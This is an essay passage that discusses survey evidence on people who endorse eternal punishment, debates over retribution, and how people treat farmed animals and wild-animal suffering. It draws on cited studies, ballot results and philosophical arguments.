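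To be counted as an endorser of eternal punishment, a person had to meet three criteria:

1. Agree with a statement in favour of it, by choosing at least 5 on a seven-point scale.
2. Choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain.
3. Say that at least 1% of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever.

The researchers did this separately for three statements, with the following results:

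| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, people should create one for everyone who is evil | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that inflicts endless, unbearable pain on those who deserve it | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or higher. One percent is about 80 million people, far more than the murderers and torturers most people have in mind when they talk about evil.

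These numbers are alarming if people meant what they said, but some may have clicked through the survey just to collect their payment. The researchers excluded people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also excluded people whose answers contradicted each other, such as those who said that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve endless pain. These exclusions removed about 65% of the original sample.

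The combined criteria give some further protection. Someone who answered at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a statement, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever" from the list of durations, and roughly a 99% chance of choosing at least 1% on the slider. The probability of doing all three is

3/7 × 1/11 × 0.99 ≈ 4%.

If everyone in the sample had clicked at random, the rates would therefore have been well below those in the table. The rates also changed little when the researchers put back the people who had failed the attention checks, and a stricter sample of 748 people gave similar though somewhat less punitive answers.

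Some careless participants tend to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them rather than click at random, and this seems to have been a particular problem outside the US and UK. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and about 11% met all three criteria. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants had passed the initial filters. The researchers also used different online panels in different countries, and even with professional translation, "evil" or "deserving" may not mean quite the same thing in each language. The difference between the two groups of countries is therefore less trustworthy than the finding that a substantial minority in each country gave these answers.

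Religious wording probably accounts for some of the support, but it can't account for most of it. A Christian or Muslim who agrees that hell should exist may be expressing faith in God's justice, without thinking that people should carry it out. Both religions reserve the final judgement for God, and many believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous. But the other two statements didn't mention hell, and their rates were only a few points lower. China, where most participants were not religious, was also among the countries with higher rates.

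The hardest objection to answer is that participants only had to agree with statements, without having to build anything, pay for it or listen to anyone suffer. A participant in a hurry might have read the statement about hell as little more than a chance to condemn evil people. *The Demand for Punishment* reports that in experiments with real money, people punish less when it costs them more, but nobody has tested how much they would pay for eternal torture. The word "deserving" in two of the statements also makes agreement easier, because it lets people picture any wrongdoer they choose.

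What people say when nothing depends on their answer may matter more than usual in this debate, though. The researchers note that a person with a sufficiently powerful AI system might only need to say what he wants, so carrying out a terrible wish would be almost as easy as ticking a box. A ruler would presumably take the question more seriously than someone earning a few dollars from a survey. But distance makes cruelty easier, and the ruler might never have to see the results.

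The share of people who would really create endless torment if they had the power is therefore probably well below the rates in the table. It could be a few per cent, but that is a guess. On duration, though, the criteria are strict enough to exclude someone who wanted torture to last for "millions of years". The same researchers' tally of historical atrocities is better evidence about people who have held such power.

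### Is it a vice to want wrongdoers to suffer?

These experiments can't settle whether the wish to punish is a bad value. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that punishment should match the offender's "internal wickedness" and must never serve merely as a means to some other good. His contemporary Jeremy Bentham thought that the main purpose of punishment should be to prevent crime, and that suffering that prevents nothing is a waste.

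The legal philosopher Michael Moore is one of the best-known modern defenders of retributivism. He holds that an offender deserving punishment is enough to justify it, and he supports this with judgements about particular cases. Critics often reply that such judgements come from anger or resentment. Moore therefore asks readers to imagine that they have committed a dreadful crime. Many decent people would feel that they deserved to be punished, and he thinks it would be strange to dismiss their guilt as a vice. He argues that if they would deserve punishment, so would anyone else who committed the same crime.

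The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso deny that anyone deserves to suffer in this way. Pereboom imagines that neuroscientists have manipulated a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill someone. Most people would hesitate to say that he deserves to suffer for it. Pereboom then replaces the neuroscientists, one step at a time, with more ordinary causes such as upbringing, and argues that no step changes what the man deserves. Caruso compares dangerous offenders to people with an infectious disease, whom society may quarantine without blame as long as it treats them well.

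Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen, who work on psychology and neuroscience, expect that a better understanding of the brain will weaken people's belief in desert. The brain tumour case gives them some support, since people stopped sentencing by desert when they could see a physical cause. But a retributivist can reply that a tumour may destroy a person's ability to think about what he is doing, while an ordinary criminal could have understood the reasons not to commit the crime and ignored them.

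What the experiments show about human values depends on which side of this dispute is right. When a player in Zurich spends one franc to take two from a cheat who will never know, the players are three francs poorer between them and nobody behaves any better. Bentham would call that pointless, but Kant could see a man upholding a fair rule at his own expense, with no ulterior motive. On Bentham's view, the Princeton students who ignored detection rates were neglecting the future victims of crimes that a harsher sentence might have prevented, while on Kant's they were refusing to make one man suffer more than he deserved as a warning to others.

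American law gives some weight to both sides. *Social-Psychological Processes Underlying Attitudes Toward Legal Punishment* notes that Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall equated retribution with vengeance and thought it incompatible with civilised conduct. But the American Law Institute later made desert the main principle for distributing punishment in its Model Penal Code, according to *The Disutility of Injustice* (Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig, 2010), which argues that doing justice may also be the most effective way to control crime. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein explain the reasoning in *Putting Desert in Its Place*: people are more likely to obey a legal system they regard as morally credible, so courts may prevent more crime by following the public's sense of what offenders deserve. If so, even someone who thinks desert is an illusion has a practical reason to respect it.

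Some of the evidence looks bad on either view. Retributivists have no reason to approve of punishing people for their generosity, or of caring more about a wrong because one happened to be the victim. Nor does retributivism support torture without end. Let *s* be the amount an offender suffers and *d* the amount he deserves. A retributivist might judge the result by

−|s − d|,

which is highest when the two are equal. She wants the offender to suffer more as long as *s* is below *d*, and less once it is above. A malicious person would go on wanting more. If unbearable pain continues forever, *s* eventually exceeds any finite *d*, so a retributivist who accepts proportionality must object to it unless some crimes are infinitely bad. Some theologians have said exactly that about offences against an infinite God, but few people would say it about offences against other people.

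People who want eternal punishment may have motives besides justice. In the survey, support for creating hell had a correlation of 0.25 with a measure of sadism that contained no questions about what anyone deserves. That correlation is modest, so many of these people may be sincere about justice and simply not have thought about what "forever" means. It doesn't show whether they would still want eternal punishment after thinking about it.

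How much harm a retributivist might do depends on how many people she thinks are guilty. A moderate one might do little harm in a peaceful future, because there would be very few murders to punish. But if those in power come to regard unbelievers, political opponents or some other large group as wicked, they could want millions of people to suffer and still think of themselves as just.

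## How people treat farmed animals

Very few people think chickens deserve to suffer or would enjoy hurting one. Farming therefore shows how much harm people will accept when they have no ill will toward the victims and get something they like in return.

### The numbers

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That is about eleven for every person, and most were chickens. The total rose by 1.85% in a year, roughly twice as fast as the human population.

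Fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that people slaughtered 130 billion farmed fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) estimates that people caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019.

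Most farmed animals live on factory farms, which confine large numbers of animals, usually indoors and in cramped conditions. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) puts the share at 99% in the United States. The global estimate is 74% for land animals and 94% once farmed fish are included, but both of these figures are shaky. They come from Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, who warn that the figure for land animals relies heavily on an older source with an unclear method. The higher figure also assumes that practically all fish farms are factory farms. About 23 billion of the 31 billion land animals alive at any time are on factory farms, and adding some 111 billion farmed fish gives

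(23 + 111) ÷ (31 + 111) ≈ 94%.

### Chickens that outgrow their legs

A poultry owner who wanted cheaper chicken and didn't care how the birds fared could breed them for faster growth without an AI system. Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, raised chickens from three generations of breeding on the same feed. At eight weeks old, the 1957 type weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 type weighed 4.2 kilograms.

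Many chickens bred for meat grow too heavy for their legs. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed 51,000 birds in British flocks at an average age of 40 days, shortly before slaughter, and found that 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all. Breeders have since paid more attention to leg health, but Our World in Data (2024) reports that many chickens still struggle to stand for long once they are six weeks old.

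Danbury, Weeks and colleagues (2000) tested whether lame chickens are in pain or just clumsy by offering lame and healthy birds two feeds, one of which contained a painkiller. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, they report that lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and that the lamest birds ate the most, which is good evidence that lameness hurts.

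### What people say and what they eat

People say they dislike much of this. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found that 52.7% of Americans supported a ban on factory farming in 2021 and 49.1% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* reports 56% support for a factory-farming ban in Britain and 45% in the United States. Innovate Animal Ag, an organisation that promotes new farming technology, found that 58% of Americans disapprove of using AI to pack animals more densely, which is close to the poultry owner's plan.

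These figures are hard to believe because only about 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Some respondents can't have considered that a ban on slaughterhouses would remove nearly all meat from the shops. Faunalytics' *Looking Closer At U.S. Attitudes Toward Factory Farming* describes a repeat study in which support for the ban fell from 47% to 34% after the researchers adjusted for people who had misunderstood the question.

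Even so, many people care about animals and eat them anyway. Psychologists call this the *meat paradox*, and one way people live with it is by thinking less of the animal's mind. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, found that people credit an animal with fewer mental abilities if they consider it fit to eat. This could be because people prefer to eat less intelligent animals, so the researchers asked meat eaters to rate the minds of a cow and a sheep, and told them that one would graze while the other would go to an abattoir. Participants gave the animal bound for the abattoir a lower rating, although its fate had no bearing on its mental abilities. In another experiment, people who expected to eat meat within minutes also lowered their ratings, and those who did so felt less uncomfortable.

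Someone who was indifferent to cows would have no reason to do this. The experiments suggest that many meat eaters have some concern for animals and find ways to quieten it. They also suggest that some ignorance about animals is convenient, in which case facts alone may not remove it.

### Three votes

A vote is better evidence than a survey because it can change the law. Three recent votes had very different results:

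| Vote | What the measure would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 12 (2018) | Give hens, calves and breeding pigs more space, and end the sale of eggs from caged hens | 62.7% |
| Switzerland, factory-farming initiative (2022) | Abolish factory farming within 25 years and apply the new standards to imports | 37.1% |
| Denver, Ordinance 309 (2024) | Close the city's only slaughterhouse and forbid new ones | 36% |

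California's measure passed by 7.6 million votes to 4.5 million, according to UC Law SF (2018), which looks like a clear victory for compassion. Some who voted against it may also have cared about hens. The official voter guide from the California Secretary of State (2018) printed an opposing argument that the measure was too weak because it would allow cages until at least 2022.

The Swiss result (Swiss Federal Statistical Office, 2022) can also be read in more than one way. The initiative would have given cows, pigs and chickens regular access to the outdoors and considerably more space. The government opposed it, arguing that it would breach trade agreements and raise farmers' costs and food prices (PoultryMed, *Swiss reject initiative to ban factory farming*, 2022). But according to *Abolishing factory farming in Switzerland*, by Peter, one of the campaign's leaders, the main dispute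 was whether existing law was already strict enough. A voter who believed that Swiss animals lived fairly well could reject the initiative without being indifferent to them.

Denver voters rejected Initiated Ordinance 309, which would have closed the city's only slaughterhouse, with 64.26% against in the unofficial result (Denver7, *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309*). The plant killed nearly half a million lambs a year, and closing it would have eliminated 160 jobs, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Opponents campaigned under the name "Stop the Ban, Protect Jobs". They could also have argued that other plants would kill the lambs instead, since the measure did nothing to reduce the demand for lamb. However, Denver voters also rejected a ban on new fur products, by 58% to 42% in an early count (Axios, *Election results*, 2024), and fur is much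 easier to give up than meat.

The Denver figure is close to the 34% who still supported a slaughterhouse ban in the adjusted survey, and far below the 49% in the unadjusted one. One city is a weak check on a national poll, but the Denver result suggests the lower number is more accurate.

### Why people vote against the eggs they buy

When Californians voted for Proposition 12, only about 15% of the eggs they bought were cage-free. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched the votes in 18,837 precincts with sales from local shops. Cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen. Californians eat about 300 eggs each per year, or 25 dozen, so switching would have cost

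25 × $1.37 ≈ $34

per person. One hen lays roughly that many eggs in a year. Most shoppers were therefore declining to pay about $34 a year to keep one hen out of a cage, whether or not they thought of it that way.

Vukina and his co-authors argue that the same person can sensibly buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. Suppose it bothers Maria by λ dollars whenever caged hens produce a dozen eggs, whoever eats them. Let *p* be the extra price of cage-free eggs and *N* the number of other people who buy a dozen caged eggs. In the shop, Maria pays *p* and changes one dozen, so she chooses cage-free eggs if

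λ > p.

If a ban passes, she still pays only *p* more, but everyone else has to switch too. She therefore supports the ban if

λ > p ÷ (1 + N).

With a price difference of $1.37 and a million other buyers, Maria will support the ban even if each dozen caged eggs bothers her only as much as losing slightly more than a ten-thousandth of a cent. In the rule for indifferent people (w × h > c), the ban multiplies the harm she can prevent (h) by a million and leaves her own cost (c) unchanged. She could therefore vote for the ban while giving hens almost no weight.

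The voting data partly fit this account. The gap between votes and purchases was larger where cage-free eggs cost more, as the model predicts. It was smaller where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties. Vukina and colleagues use membership in those parties as a stand-in for not caring about hens, though it is a crude measure.

Other evidence points to ignorance. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with real food and money. Participants chose between snacks, including a cookie made with cage-free eggs and a cheaper one made with ordinary eggs, and then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. The results gave some support to the explanations that shoppers wrongly believe they are already buying cage-free eggs and that people go along with what others seem to want. They did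 not support the explanation that Vukina and colleagues prefer.

### Would people change their minds?

If ignorance were the main problem, learning the facts should change how people behave. Social Change Lab found that people who knew more about common farming practices opposed them more strongly, but this may be because people who already cared had read more about the subject.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, randomly assigned university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

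A little reflection changed some students' behaviour, but most of the meat eating continued. The students spent only one class session and some reading on the subject. Years of reflection might have a larger effect, or a smaller one, since people who keep eating meat would have more time to find excuses for it.

Habit also explains part of how people treat farmed animals. *Rationalizing meat consumption* (Piazza, Ruby and colleagues, 2015) found that more than four-fifths of the reasons meat eaters gave for eating meat were that it is natural, normal, necessary or nice. Saying that meat is normal does little more than describe the habit. Most adults in rich countries don't need to eat meat, so the claim that it is necessary is false for them.

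Some people hold a considered view that animals matter less, but this view may be less deeply rooted in human nature than it seems. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked children and adults who should be saved from a sinking boat. Almost all adults preferred to save one person over a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs, but most children aged five to nine would save several dogs over one person. Adults may have learned a prejudice, or they may understand something about human lives that young children don't.

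### Do human interests come first?

In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring one's own species and denied that it is like racism. He argued that there is no neutral point of view from which to rank human beings and other creatures, and that people may reasonably side with humanity as they do with other groups they belong to. Other defenders argue that death and pain may harm a person more than a hen, because a person can make plans, keep promises and dread next year.

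Peter Singer, a well-known critic of factory farming, replies that equal suffering matters equally, regardless of species. He accepts that people's greater abilities can make some harms worse for them, but argues that those abilities don't reduce the pain a chicken feels from a broken leg.

Someone can consider the treatment of farmed animals a moral catastrophe without going as far as Singer. People slaughter around 70 billion chickens a year, and a typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks, so roughly eight billion are alive at any time. If a chicken's suffering counted for one hundredth as much as the same suffering in a person, the treatment of these birds would be about as bad as doing the same thing to 80 million people. This calculation assumes that suffering can be added up across individuals, which some philosophers deny. Nobody knows how much to discount a chicken's suffering,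 but only an enormous discount would make this a minor problem.

Putting human interests first is also different from ignoring those of animals. A father may feed his own children before his neighbour's, but he may not break the neighbour's child's leg to save money on groceries. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, more or less* that people have a higher moral status than animals, but he still regards the way people treat animals as a moral horror. The defence is strongest when the human interest is serious, as it is for a poor family that depends on its goats or a worker in Denver who would lose his job, and much weaker when a shopper would save $1.37.

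The evidence therefore suggests that most people care only a little about farmed animals, avoid thinking about them, and rarely have to defend caring so little or avoiding the subject.

### Cheap substitutes

People who give little weight to animals' welfare may still stop harming them if a cheap substitute becomes available, as the poultry owner's case showed. Cars ended most of the hard labour that people forced on horses without requiring people to care more about horses. *Cultivated meat*, which companies grow from animal cells without raising and killing an animal, could similarly reduce the harm to chickens.

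But technology can also make it easier to harm animals, as the fast-growing chicken did. Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat less meat, fears that obedient AI will do the same. He notes in *The real AI nightmare* (Los Angeles Times) that large producers such as Tyson Foods have begun experimenting with AI in raising and processing animals.

Cultivated meat has had almost no effect on the meat market so far. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) puts world meat production at 374 million tonnes in 2024, 7 million more than in 2023. American regulators cleared several new cultivated products in 2025, including a salmon from the company Wildtype. But Believer Meats, which had built a large factory in North Carolina, shut down that December, soon after regulators cleared its chicken.

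Price may not be the only obstacle to replacing farmed meat with lab-grown meat. *Consumer preferences for farm-raised meat, lab-grown meat, and plant-based meat alternatives* (Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk, 2020) reports a survey in which Americans made hypothetical choices between kinds of beef. The researchers estimated that at equal prices, 72% of those who bought anything would choose farm-raised beef and only 5% would choose lab-grown. Few of these people can have tasted lab-grown beef, so their answers may reflect its unfamiliarity more than a settled preference. Still, if they would pay extra for meat from a slaughtered animal, selling lab-grown meat at the same price would not be enough to change what they buy.

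Governments have also started to ban cultivated meat, a substitute for meat from farmed animals. Italy did so in 2023, and Florida and Alabama followed in 2024. In 2025, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska passed bans, while Indiana and Texas prohibited sales for two years. Supporters of these laws said they were protecting farmers and consumers. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he was saving people from a global elite that wanted to force them to eat meat from a petri dish.

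None of this shows malice towards animals. A rancher who lobbies for a ban wants to keep his income, and would presumably be just as hostile to a rival who treated cattle worse. Legislators passed the bans, and many of their voters may have no opinion on them. But the hopeful argument assumes that indifferent people won't oppose a harmless alternative once it exists. A shopper may lose nothing by switching, but a rancher may lose his whole livelihood, so he has much more reason to call his state senator. The bans also shrink the market for the alternative, which makes it harder for producers to build the large factories that might lower its price.

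## The wish to keep nature wild

*Wild-animal suffering* is the hunger, disease, predation and early death that animals undergo in nature. Unlike the suffering on poultry farms, which people cause, it would continue if every human left the planet. Most people want to protect wild places and otherwise leave them much as they are. Some philosophers regard this preference as a grave moral mistake, and others as one of the better things about people.

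### What people would do for wild animals

In GlobeScan's *Connected by Nature* (2025), 73% of American adults agreed that taking care of nature is a civic duty, although taking care of nature could mean little more than picking up litter. An older survey asked more than 1,900 Americans about wilderness. According to CAES Field Report's *Survey shows public values wilderness land*, 55.7% thought the country did not protect enough of it, and respondents ranked clean water as the most important of 13 benefits of wilderness. *How the Public Views Wilderness*, a Forest Service summary, concludes that people supported wilderness mostly for its ecological value and for benefits they get without going there, and less for the chance to visit.

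These findings don't show what people think about the animals' suffering. Sleegers, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes*, put that question to 830 people in the UK. About 90% said they care about wild animals in pain whether the cause is human or natural, according to Faunalytics' *Understanding People's Attitudes Towards Wild Animal Welfare*. Their support for doing something about it depended heavily on the method:

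| Way of helping wild animals | Average support (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Help in natural disasters | 6.39 |
| Monitoring and rescue | 6.00 |
| Vaccinating and healing the sick | 5.65 |
| Providing for basic needs | 5.55 |
| Research | 4.51 |
| Controlling fertility | 4.02 |
| Genetic modification | 2.64 |

The sample wasn't representative (62% were women), but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap between vaccinating animals and redesigning them. Sleegers and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which 83% of people found it acceptable to feed starving herbivores in winter. Scientists seem to have similar views. Animal Ethics' *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* found mostly favourable responses to proposed research projects, including one on vaccination.

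The British survey provides little evidence about attitudes to predation, because its only statement about predators also mentioned disease. Faunalytics' *Wild Animal Suffering* describes an online survey of 1,371 Americans on whether humanity should remove or reduce predators and manage the numbers of their prey directly. Support was relatively low at first. It was higher for taking "steps" to reduce suffering, even if these changed nature significantly. After participants read a paragraph about humanity's role as a steward of nature, support for reducing predators rose by roughly 10%, so some of the opposition may come from people never having thought about the idea.

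Some people act on their concern for wild animals. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) cites a study of Australian volunteers who rescue injured and orphaned marsupials, which found that they spent an average of 31.6 hours a week and 5,300 Australian dollars a year on this work.

### Two thousand eggs

One possible reason for leaving nature alone is the belief that wild animals are mostly doing well. The British participants leaned towards this belief, averaging 5.05 out of 7 on statements such as "Wild animals generally thrive". But those who held it more strongly also cared slightly more about wild animals (r = 0.19), so the belief doesn't seem to be what stops people from caring.

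It may still be false. Suppose a female fish lays 2,000 eggs in her life and the population is stable. On average, two of her young survive to breed, replacing her and her mate, and the share that die first is

(2,000 − 2) ÷ 2,000 = 99.9%.

In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a new field called *welfare biology*, which would study which animals can feel, what their lives are like and what people might do about it. As Groff explains in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ng noticed that most wild animals have far more offspring than can survive and speculated that the average animal suffers more than it enjoys. He called this the Buddhist Premise and offered a mathematical proof of it.

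Biologists use the term *r-selection* for the strategy of having many young and giving each little or no care. In *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, Horta (2010) claims that because most of these young starve or get eaten soon after birth, suffering in nature vastly outweighs happiness, and that anyone who cares about animals should therefore want to intervene. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik adds that small animals such as minnows and insects probably experience nearly all the happiness and suffering in nature. Even the adults often live only weeks or months, which leaves little time for happiness to make up for a painful death.

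The argument is easier to judge with some symbols. Let *V* be the total well-being in a surviving fish's life, and let *d* be how bad it is to live briefly and die young. The average well-being of the 2,000 young is

(2V − 1,998d) ÷ 2,000,

which is positive only if *V* is greater than 999*d*. Each survivor would need a life good enough to make up for 999 early deaths.

### The error in Ng's proof

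In Ng's mathematical argument, feelings help animals reproduce but use up resources. An animal that enjoys success and suffers from failure has more reason to try to succeed. Natural selection should therefore favour a large difference between how success and failure feel, within the limits of the species' resources.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the original proof and worked through a corrected example. Let *n* be the number of animals that fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. A successful animal spends resources *e* on enjoyment, and a failing one spends *s* on suffering. Selection then maximises

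ln(αe + 1) + ln(αs + 1),

where the first term is the enjoyment, the second is the suffering, and α measures how much feeling a unit of resources produces. The average animal's budget is fixed at

M = (e + ns) ÷ (n + 1).

The solution has αe + 1 = n(αs + 1). If failure is very common, severe suffering becomes an inefficient way to motivate animals because so many of them undergo it, so each failing animal should suffer less. The earlier intuition did not include this effect.

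The results depend heavily on the budget. The table applies the formula to a species with nine failures per success and to the fish with 2,000 eggs, which has 999:

| Failures per success | Budget (α × M) | Enjoyment of one success | Suffering per failure | Suffering of all the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.105 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| 999 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
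| 999 | 3 | 7.6 | 0.69 | 693 |

With the smaller budget, the fish's enjoyment is almost seven times as great as its suffering, although 99.9% of the young die early. With the larger budget, its suffering is about ninety times as great as its enjoyment. Nobody has measured the budget of a real species, and the model is too simple to apply reliably to real fish.

Groff and Ng therefore withdrew the claim that suffering must predominate, but did not claim the opposite. Their example suggests that the balance may lean more towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences. Groff suspects that the original result influenced many people who never read it, because later writings on wild animals often cited several sources that all relied on Ng's paper.

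Tomasik congratulated them on the correction in a comment under the post, but said he had never given the proof much weight. He thinks it is better to judge by watching animals and reading about their lives. He also said suffering will always predominate for him, because he believes one creature's pleasure cannot outweigh another's unbearable pain. No discovery about fish could refute that belief, since it is about how to weigh feelings rather than how many there are.

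### What the pessimists still need to show

The pessimistic view depends on very young animals being able to suffer. Sandler and Palmer report general agreement that mammals and birds can feel, and strong evidence that reptiles, amphibians, bony fish, and octopuses and their relatives can too. Claims about insects remain disputed. But evidence that a grown fish feels pain doesn't show that a day-old larva does, and an egg presumably feels nothing when a predator swallows it.

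If only 100 of the 2,000 young live long enough to feel anything, and 98 of those die early, the life of each of the two survivors needs to outweigh 49 early deaths instead of 999. If the capacity to suffer develops even later, the early deaths may hardly count.

The short lives also have to be bad on balance. A young fish that feeds for a week and is then swallowed in a second may have had a fairly good week, while one that starves slowly has probably had a terrible one. Counting deaths does not distinguish between them. Longer-lived animals have a better chance of a life worth living. A deer that lives for eight years and takes fifteen minutes to die spends about 1/280,000 of its life dying, although it may have been cold or hungry for long stretches of the rest.

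In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), Browning and Veit argue that some researchers have replaced an idyllic picture of nature with an equally careless "hellish" one. They agree that wild animals suffer from many causes, but think these researchers exaggerate the amount of suffering.

People also disagree about what makes an animal's life good. Many animal-welfare scientists now judge it by how the animal feels and whether it gets what it wants, while conservationists have traditionally put more weight on natural behaviour. Neither measure is obviously right. To illustrate this, Sandler and Palmer note that fighting is natural for many male animals but can kill them, and that captive orangutans may enjoy computer games even though playing them is highly unnatural.

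### Should anyone stop the lion?

Even if most wild animals have bad lives, people may have no duty to intervene. In *The Moral Problem of Predation*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people do at least have a moral reason to reduce predation if they can do so without causing greater harm. He says suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, and cites Martha Nussbaum's point that a painful death is as bad for a gazelle when a tiger causes it as when a person does.

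McMahan accepts that the reason not to cause suffering is generally stronger than the reason to prevent it, but the weaker reason still counts. Most people think a hiker should help an injured stranger, and advocates for wild animals think she should also turn over a tortoise that is stuck on its back. If she should do that for one tortoise, they see no principled reason to ignore the others.

In McMahan's account, people could end predation by sterilising predators until they died out, or one day by changing predators' genes so that their descendants ate plants. He doesn't recommend trying either on a large scale with present knowledge, but he thinks his argument already applies to some decisions. When he wrote, only a few hundred Siberian tigers remained, and losing them would probably have had little further effect on the region's ecology. Restoring a large population would cause their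 prey more terror and pain indefinitely. He sees this as a reason to let the tigers disappear, unless another predator would take their place.

Most people find this preposterous. McMahan replies that nearly all white people in the American South once thought slavery was acceptable, and that self-interest, religious dogma and prejudice distort beliefs about animals in a similar way. He therefore regards the wish to preserve predation as a widespread moral failing and doesn't think its popularity justifies it.

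The comparison with slavery is stronger for meat eating than for predation. Slave owners profited from slavery and meat eaters get food, but hardly anyone gains from a lion killing a gazelle, apart from people who run safaris or make nature documentaries. Religious belief and habit could still bias people. McMahan also points out that people sometimes sympathize with the prey. Viewers of a video in which a herd of buffalo rescues a calf from lions are relieved when the calf gets away, even though the lions may go hungry.

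### The case for leaving nature alone

People who want to keep nature wild can agree with McMahan that a gazelle's pain is bad, but they have several reasons for leaving the lion alone.

One objection to reducing predation is that it could easily make things worse. Without predators, herbivores may multiply until they run out of food, and many would then starve instead of being killed more quickly. McMahan considers this a strong objection to almost any attempt now. But he expects the science of ecology to improve, and recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

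Critics think he underestimates the difficulty. Sandler and Palmer quote the philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves, who see no reason to expect interventions to reduce suffering rather than increase it. Helping one animal often harms another, since a rabbit that survives a disease may eat food another rabbit needed. Advocates of intervention reply that people should eventually redesign whole ecosystems instead of changing one thing at a time. But a system that kept animals from harming one another might be more like an enormous zoo than an ecosystem, and someone would have to keep it running.

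This objection is much weaker against some interventions than others. Getting rid of the New World screwworm, a parasite that causes enormous suffering in wild animals, might well do more good than harm. Not knowing the side effects is a reason to test such measures carefully, but it is no reason to keep parasites once people know it is safe to remove them.

Another objection is that wild animals have a right to live their own lives. The philosopher Tom Regan wrote that wildlife managers should let animals be, and compared the animals to "other nations". Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form sovereign communities, whose affairs people have no right to reorganise. Some critics also see a colonial attitude in plans by a small group of educated, affluent people to rearrange other creatures' lives for the creatures' own good.

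McMahan replies that a species may do well even when most of its members do not. In some species, only about 1% of the young reach adulthood, so it is odd to praise their general competence at living. He also compares predation to the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, when leaving the country to settle its own affairs meant leaving one group to kill another. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a lion has to kill to survive. Still, staying away does not seem to respect the independence of an animal that is being eaten. Regan's argument works better against managing how animals mate, move and raise their young.

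People may also owe more to some animals than to others. A farmer who breeds a hen and puts her in a cage is responsible for her in a way that nobody is responsible for a starving vole. Clare Palmer and others have defended views on which people have strong duties to animals in their care but may have only a duty not to harm most wild ones. Someone who holds such a view can campaign against factory farms and let the vole starve without being inconsistent.

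Many people think that something valuable is lost when a species dies out, even if no individual animal is worse off. McMahan accepts this but denies that the loss always outweighs suffering. He imagines a repellent, nearly extinct predator that lives in a remote place and eats only people. Few would tell the local people to put up with it for the sake of the species. He argues that if human suffering can outweigh a species' value, enough animal suffering can too.

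That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a species is worth preserving whatever the consequences. It works less well against someone who values many things, including the tiger, the forest, the long history that produced them and what people can learn from them, and doubts that we can measure them all on one scale. Sandler and Palmer note that if only welfare matters, and most wild lives are bad and beyond help, then the huge decline in wild vertebrates over the past fifty years seems to be good news. A few utilitarians might accept this, but most people would conclude that the theory had left something out.

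The ecologist Paul Falkowski objected more bluntly to an earlier article by McMahan: "Your values are not the values of nature." McMahan answered that ecology can be used to predict what an intervention will do, but not to judge whether the result is good. He is right, and the same is true of biological arguments for his own view, since the number of fish that die young doesn't determine how much a wild ocean is worth.

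### Valuing wilderness without malice

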